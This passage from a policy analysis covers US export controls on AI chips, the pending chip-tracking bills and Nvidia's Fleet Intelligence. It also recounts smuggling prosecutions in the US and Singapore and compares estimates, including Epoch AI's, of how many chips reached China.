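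The committee wanted BIS to require licences for cloud access both at foreign data centres that use exported chips and at cloud providers in the United States. The November rule covers only the foreign data centres. The committee also wanted BIS to stop using a low transistor count as grounds to exempt chips from foundry checks, and BIS has partly done so.

Congress is close to passing three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act deals mainly with tracking.

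| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main aim | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Senator Tom Cotton; Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster | Require a way to track or monitor advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, restrict remote access and give Congress more oversight of licences | Cleared for the defence bill |
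| Match Act | Senator Pete Ricketts | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Representative Mike Lawler | Give BIS explicit power over remote access | Not law, and not one of the three bills in the package |

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Congress had not yet released the final text and still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

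The details may therefore differ from earlier descriptions. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, whereas a few days earlier Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban. The White House also added remote-access provisions to the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If these provisions survive, they could help settle whether BIS had the authority to issue its November rule.

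Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The bill would require a way to establish where chips are and make manufacturers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Warren told reporters that every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

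The bill allows a choice of data centre inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal from the chip itself, according to Infobae's account of an MIT Technology Review report, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The Commerce Department would write the detailed requirements, so much would depend on which methods it accepted. If it accepted sworn statements alone, a front company could lie in them as it can in its other paperwork, whereas a signal from the chip would be harder to fake.

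The bill would also reveal only where a chip is and would not provide a way to switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting.

The White House has become more receptive. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove from the defence package an earlier bill by Banks that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. In early November 2026 it was commenting on the new bills but had not endorsed them, and by 5 December it had signalled support for some of the measures, Mint reports. If the package fails, its supporters will probably try again after Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

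### Former officials and the case for tighter controls

Several former officials have argued for such measures. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith supported the Chip Security Act to address smuggling and the Remote Access Security Act to address rentals. He also asked Congress to check whether BIS has enough staff, technical expertise and intelligence support, since new laws would add to its work.

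Feith based his case partly on research by two former National Security Council officials, Chris McGuire and Saif Khan. McGuire has argued that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Khan co-wrote an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If they are right, smuggled Nvidia chips are very valuable to Chinese developers, who have few good substitutes, and better tracking matters more than it would if Chinese factories could soon supply alternatives.

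Some supporters of tighter controls had reservations about particular versions of them. Feith said there were some good reasons to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but he blamed the administration for failing to replace it. McGuire made a similar complaint about the gap that opened for Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Feith also warned that controls on chipmaking equipment cannot fully work while Dutch and Japanese suppliers still serve China.

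### How Nvidia changed its position

Nvidia used to argue that there was little to track, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. In October 2026 the company told MIT Technology Review that the diversion uncovered so far was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. But Feith cited an independent estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power.

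In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Nvidia had already introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips, in December 2025, and had confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in.

Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill, but what the company did next supports his account.

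Huang resigned on 12 November after disclosures about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him on 23 November. A week later, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software will verify the location and identity of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

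In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply the November rule worldwide and encouraged Congress to give the rule a clear basis in law, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia said it would let Congress and the administration decide which chips China may buy and how many.

The new requirement is a real change, but it has a large gap. It applies to neoclouds, so it would not cover a front company that buys servers as an ordinary business. Fleet Intelligence currently monitors a little over 100,000 chips, while Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia can also narrow or drop the requirement at any time, because it is company policy and not law.

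Some of Nvidia's business partners are willing to accept tracking if it gets them licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence for that reason. He also worried that the new rules could be "vilifying an entire region" and would burden honest customers who had already passed background checks.

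On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, with the smuggling happening somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A server can indeed change hands several times after Nvidia sells the chips inside it. That is also a reason to check a chip's location directly, which can show that the chip is in the wrong country even when nobody can trace every resale.

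## What criminal cases and investigations show about smuggling

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have described some of these resales in detail. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, with alleged sums in the billions of dollars.

Court cases are good evidence of how smugglers got past particular checks, but they are a poor measure of how much smuggling there is, because investigators mostly catch people who grew too ambitious or gave somebody a reason to talk. Many of the accounts come only from prosecutors, and several defendants deny them.

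### The Supermicro servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the largest US case. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker, with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. They did not charge the company, which says it was a victim.

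According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers containing Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the buyer was a Thai company and the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

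The often-quoted figure of $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a figure for deliveries to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went there. They allege that "massive quantities" went over the whole period, but their press release doesn't give a total or a count of chips.

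Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

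The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025. When the Commerce Department came to inspect in December, Sun and another broker brought out some of the same replicas and put labels and serial numbers on them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. By then, the servers sent in the spring had been gone for about seven months. An FBI official put the number of diverted servers in the hundreds, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of replicas. This discrepancy is another reason not to convert the dollar figures into numbers of chips.

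Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, one related to obstructing justice, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported. His plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't prove that Liaw took part. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

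In August 2026 Supermicro's independent directors said they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). In 2024 a director had reviewed 11 of the company's export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme was already running. If prosecutors are right, the conspirators were forging paperwork so that this kind of review would find nothing.

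### A shell company in Texas

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case that prosecutors made public in December 2025. Hsu founded the company in 2014 but left it inactive until October 2024, when he began ordering H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. He ran it from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Companies and people with links to China wired in more than $50 million, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

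Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. He then sent them through Singapore and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, with shipping papers that described them as ordinary servers or adapters. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta, and Hsu was arrested in May.

The $160 million reported in headlines is the value of the chips Hsu bought or tried to buy. He paid about $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. The US attorney said investigators kept roughly $100 million worth from going overseas.

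Prosecutors also charged two men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in related schemes. They accuse Gong of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. They say Yuan helped recruit people to inspect mislabelled goods and told them to conceal the destination. An undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse, and the next day agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million. Adding up the sums in the charges would include that equipment, even though it never left New Jersey.

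The number of chips delivered is at least as hard to work out from other American cases. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses three people of having "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company, to be sent to China through Thailand. A conspiracy charge does not require prosecutors to show that the chips arrived.

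### Singapore's fraud case

An anonymous tip led Singapore's police to Aperia, a group of companies. Prosecutors accuse its former chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, and two colleagues of lying to Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they ordered. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Supermicro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

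In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingjie, and two companies where Shi held senior posts. Prosecutors say the companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions for more than $100 million, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. That is about $110,000 per server, well below the usual price of a machine with eight H100s, so some of the servers may have held fewer or weaker chips. The Singaporean authorities say only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips.

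They also have not said that it went to China. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that it was unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Prosecutors have charged the defendants with offences such as fraud and money laundering. They can win by proving that the defendants lied to the suppliers, even if nobody ever finds the servers. The Straits Times reported that Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027.

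Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, while the company said it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Foreign police may have no quick way to make an American manufacturer hand over its sales records.

### Megaspeed

The authorities have not announced charges against Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick. Bloomberg reported that its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. This made it Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. The figure covers all its imports, and a company that rents out computing power, as Megaspeed says it does, would need to import a lot of chips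 for legal reasons.

Megaspeed is under suspicion partly because of its ownership. Bloomberg called it a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, though its immediate parent, Swiftdata, is Singaporean. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, traced the ownership further and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ties can be much weaker than control.

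The headquarters test is also hard to apply to this kind of ownership. If a chain of companies ends in a Singaporean firm whose shareholders are Chinese individuals, a seller could argue that the test did not apply. The ownership checks BIS introduced in November should at least reveal such shareholders.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said Megaspeed kept buying chips afterward. He also asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). If he is right about the purchases, banning one company by name did little to prevent them.

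The two departments did not disclose what the inspectors found. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November it said an American law firm would review its compliance and take a full inventory of its chips. Singapore and the United States are still investigating. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*, citing a single unnamed source, reports that the Justice Department is also examining whether entities linked to Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped smuggle Supermicro products. Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer.

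BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. It did not find that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. One of the six, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba might have made such an arrangement to rent chips in Malaysia or to obtain them in China, and the listing does not show which.

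McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect, because BIS left out a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answered that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers these chips. On that reading, the listing means BIS will presume against granting the seven companies any licence. This seems right for the most powerful chips.

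### Which records would have exposed the diversion earlier

The Singapore servers may have stayed in Malaysia, and Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. In these two cases, tracking should be judged by whether its records would have settled the suspicion sooner.

| Case | Licence application | Proof of final owner | Repeat inspection | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Possibly, given the size of the orders | Probably not | Only if inspectors tested the machines | Probably, within weeks or months |
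| Hsu | No | No | A visit before the first sale would have been enough | Only after the first chips arrived |
| Singapore | Possibly | Probably not | Yes, after the first resale | Yes, for the final country |
| Megaspeed | Yes, for questions about ownership | Possibly | Yes, with a full count of chips | Yes, for chips in use |

In 2024, orders like those in the Supermicro and Singapore cases generally needed no licence, so BIS had no routine way to learn of them. BIS would now receive a licence application for such an order, and an official might well ask how an obscure company planned to house $2.5 billion of servers. The Supermicro defendants had allegedly prepared for such a question by forging leases. To detect the forgery, BIS would have had to contact the landlord or check whether the building had enough electricity for the servers.

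Hsu would not have applied for an export licence under any version of the rules. He bought the chips inside the United States, where the sale needed no such licence, and then disguised them. The best evidence against him was available to the people he did business with. His company had done nothing for ten years, then suddenly began spending tens of millions of dollars, much of it from China, out of an empty office. His supplier could have discovered the empty office by visiting, and his bank could see where the money came from.

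Proof of ownership would have helped little in most of these cases. Hsu is an American citizen who used his own company, and Wei is Singaporean. Prosecutors accuse the Supermicro and Aperia defendants of lying about who would use the servers, and an accurate shareholder register would not have revealed the users. Megaspeed is the exception because its ownership is unclear. A seller that had asked who owned the company in 2023 might have learned some of what C4ADS later found, unless the registered shareholders were holding shares for someone else.

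Inspections have a mixed record. Supermicro's auditors and a Commerce Department officer both went to inspect the servers, and the defendants allegedly had replicas ready each time. A third visit of the same kind would probably have found more replicas, but an inspector who asked to see a random selection of servers switched on would have been much harder to fool. Finding the servers still in boxes was also suspicious, since a genuine data-centre company has little reason to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing computers in a warehouse. A simpler visit might have worked in Singapore, where the alleged resales ran from May 2024 to February 2025. An inspector who went to Aperia after the first few and found machines missing could have stopped most of the rest.

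A single inspection can also fail when everything the inspector sees is real. In December 2025 the press reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained chips through "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia, which passed their audits before the servers were dismantled and the chips sent to China. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* attributes the account to Tom's Hardware, and no court has tested it. The Supermicro indictment three months later made elaborate schemes to deceive inspectors seem more plausible, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek. If the report is accurate, only an unannounced second visit or continuous monitoring of the chips would have revealed the move.

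Of the four checks, a location check would have been the hardest for the Supermicro defendants to defeat with false paperwork. A replica cannot respond to a signal meant for a working chip, and a new label does not change where the real chip is. Users in China could have prevented the chips from responding by keeping them offline. The buyer's claim that it was storing the servers would have explained the lack of response for a while, but hardly from April until December. For Hsu's customers, the check would have come too late to stop the first shipment, though it might have prevented the next.

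A location check could show whether Megaspeed's chips had been smuggled into China or were in Malaysia and rented to Chinese customers, who used them over the internet. Import records look the same in both cases. But a lack of records does not explain the whole delay, since BIS had inspected the company 17 months before listing it.

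## What trade records and statistical estimates show about the scale of smuggling

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. Researchers look for traces in customs statistics and Chinese purchasing records, and they build statistical models that start from known cases and allow for undetected ones. The most detailed of these models is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. It gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

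### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs figures

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in official statistics, as an export from one and an import into the other. Economists call the paired figures mirror trade data. If the importing country records far more than the exporting country, someone may have concealed some of the exports.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records of server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

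Smuggling would explain why the Malaysian figure is the lower one. Malaysia has required permits since 2025 for exporting or transhipping powerful US-origin AI chips, so smugglers have good reason to lie to its customs officers. They have less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling such chips is legal in China, although the government discourages companies from buying them. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport inspected a shipment declared as electrical components and found 30 AI servers worth about $12.2 million, bound for another Asian country, which the officers did not name. If the servers had got through, Malaysia's statistics would have recorded them as components. Smugglers had less reason to lie in 2024, before the permit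 rule, so it would help to know how much of the gap comes from each year.

Two innocent explanations, shipping charges and transit delays, don't account for the gap. Import figures usually include freight and insurance while export figures don't, but that adds only a few per cent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Transit delays only affect goods shipped near the beginning or end of the two years.

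Indirect trade is a more serious possibility. China, like most countries, attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, even if they arrive from somewhere else. If a factory in the Malaysian state of Johor sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn had assembled server racks in Johor since 2023. Supermicro's new plant there began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

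Selling through Hong Kong would not make the trade legal if the servers held controlled chips, but many servers don't. Some have no AI chips at all, and until April 2025 Nvidia could sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the US limits. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025. Servers built in Malaysia with less than a fifth of those chips and sold through Hong Kong could account for the whole gap. A researcher could test this by checking whether the gap shrank after April 2025, and by comparing Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong with Hong Kong's re-exports to China.

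The same accounting rule can also hide smuggling. China's statistics should list a server built in Taiwan and only repacked in Malaysia as Taiwanese, so this comparison would miss it unless the importer declared the wrong origin. Smuggling through Malaysia could therefore exceed $3.2 billion even if part of the gap has a legitimate explanation.

Malaysia had enough hardware to supply smugglers on this scale. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, less than two months of imports would match the gap. But Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and the customs heading for computers covers everything from laptops to AI servers.

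The $3 billion gap is a good reason to examine individual shipments, but the figure is too uncertain to use as a measurement of smuggling. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips.

### Chips named in contracts and shipping records

The non-profit C4ADS looked for individual chips in Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that the chips were often a small part of a large order for many products, and that the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One buyer, a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry, ordered four A100s for a communications management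 platform.

Those four chips may not have been smuggled, because Nvidia could sell the A100 to China until October 2022 and a dealer might have kept some in stock. The other three purchases in the C4ADS fact sheet are even weaker evidence. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. A Peking University order included Nvidia networking equipment, which is also controlled but is not an AI chip. The entry for Minzu University lists a facial recognition server without naming its chips.

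H100s are more revealing, because Nvidia launched them after the controls began and could never freely sell them to China. Costello (2026), writing for the business-intelligence company WireScreen, studied more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found H100s as well as older chips. The study traced 374 companies involved in the trade, and many of the notices openly named Nvidia products. Costello concluded that the controls had caused shortages but had not cut off the Chinese military.

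Using shipping records, C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, several valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so there could be a legitimate reason to send a chip there, but testing would not justify sending it on to Hong Kong without a licence.

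The Hong Kong company Profit New Limited traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Those chips made up about two-thirds of the value of all 50 shipments. A smaller study, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies.

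These sums are a tiny fraction of the estimates of total smuggling. The 30 servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport were worth almost as much as everything C4ADS found in three years of shipping records. The sums are small partly because of how researchers find the chips. C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Private companies, unlike public universities, don't have to publish their purchases, and a search for "H100" will not find a server declared as an electrical component. Researchers can't estimate a total from the 56 chips because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips appears by name in published contracts.

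### How Epoch AI arrived at 660,000

Epoch AI first used court documents and press investigations to list the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips went missing or were allegedly diverted. It left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | The $2.5 billion of servers sold to the alleged front company |
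| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Chips imported, minus those Nvidia found at its sites |
| Singapore fraud cases | About 15,600 | About 15,600 | The value of the servers, about $390 million |
| Alan Hao Hsu | 1,776 | 1,776 | A plea deal |
| Seven smaller cases | About 11,000 | About 11,000 | Mostly press investigations |
| Epoch AI's total | About 157,000 | About 282,000 | |

The total in H100-equivalents is much higher because many of the chips in the two largest cases were newer B200s, which Epoch AI counts as about two and a half H100s each. It counts an A100 as less than a third of an H100.

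Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of the total, and the figures for both companies are disputable. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, but they could also have been in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not check.

The 80,000 Supermicro chips would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers, far more than the hundreds the FBI mentioned. The FBI's figure seems too low, since even the $510 million in deliveries prosecutors have specified would equal about 2,000 servers at the average price Epoch AI used. But the true number could be far below 10,000, and the Singapore servers may never have left Malaysia.

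Epoch AI allowed for much of this doubt. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for each uncertain quantity. In the simulation, the share that reached China ranged from half to all of the Supermicro servers, and from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Epoch AI then reduced the total further, typically by a fifth, in case the allegations were false or exaggerated.

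The next step was to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. Epoch AI assumed that the known cases made up about a quarter of the total, so it multiplied them by about four. A rough version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, goes like this:

- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000
- All other cases: about 30,000
- Known smuggling after the reduction for false claims: 192,000 × 0.8 ≈ 154,000
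- Total smuggling at a detection rate of 25 per cent: 154,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 614,000

The full simulation gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which the study's main text puts at 10 to 80 per cent and a footnote puts at 10 to 60. Changing only the detection rate in the rough calculation above gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents at 80 per cent and about 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

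Epoch AI based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argued that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can often find the earlier sales in the accounts. That is reasonable, but tax authorities can also audit a random sample of taxpayers to learn how much they usually miss, and nobody has done this with AI servers. Random inspections of data centres that bought controlled chips would narrow the estimate more than another list of known cases.

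As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese end of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It assumed larger sales between April and July 2025, when the H20 was banned and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips. It also added chips that users had imported without a dealer. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

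Dealers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same stock, so this second estimate is not obviously better than the first. Epoch AI averaged the two, giving more weight to the one based on known cases, and got a median of 660,000 and the published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The bottom of that range is higher than the bottom of either estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two narrows the range. The narrower range would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but both estimates rely on the same newspapers and partly on the same brokers. A more cautious lower limit would be the 180,000 from the first estimate.

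The known cases, before any reductions, equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those legal sources supplied roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. On that basis, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the median, a fifth at the bottom of the published range and nearly three-fifths at the top. Even with only 180,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the share would be about one-seventh, which makes Nvidia's description of diversion as insignificant hard to accept. These shares count only chips inside China, not computing power rented abroad.

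The estimate that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in total is at least plausible. That would be about 8 per cent of the world's stock, since Epoch AI says 660,000 was about 3 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a separate analysis of customs records and Chinese production found that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China.

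In November 2026 The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That would be more chips than in all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* says that Reuters could not verify the report, and that the network also rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers.

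Some of the 240,000 chips may therefore never have entered China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* indicates that the $7.5 billion covers all of the network's purchases, including $4.6 billion through Megaspeed, and Nvidia had found most of Megaspeed's chips at Megaspeed's own sites. The chip types don't match well either, since The Information described mostly H100s and H200s, while Epoch AI assumed most of the missing Megaspeed chips were B200s.

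Even if the allegation is correct, adding 240,000 to Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 would be wrong, because that estimate already includes a large allowance for smuggling undiscovered as of April 2026, and this network could be part of it.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

In October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *AI chip smuggling into China*, which simulated how many chips smugglers might bring into the country if they made a concerted effort. In one scenario, a few front companies posing as cloud providers bought large quantities directly from Nvidia or server manufacturers. The simulation gave a 50 per cent chance that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

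In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, eleven times the midpoint of the earlier forecast. By then they had reports from six news outlets, including one about a broker who handled a single order of 2,400 H100s. They also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised quantities implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although they called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

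CNAS modelled two smuggling routes, one in which shell companies bought small batches of chips from resellers and another in which front companies ran real cloud businesses and re-exported some of the chips they bought. Its estimates ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI estimated that 169,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, about a fifth more than the CNAS estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's larger figure of 660,000 covers two years and counts H100-equivalents instead of chips. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

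| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 2024 | 12,500 | Not given | Forecast made in 2023, assuming a concerted effort |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI | Simulation of two smuggling routes, using press reports |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | Known cases and dealer sales |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000, as added up by Epoch AI | 452,000 | CNAS figure for 2024, projected into 2025 |
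| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | Known cases and dealer sales |

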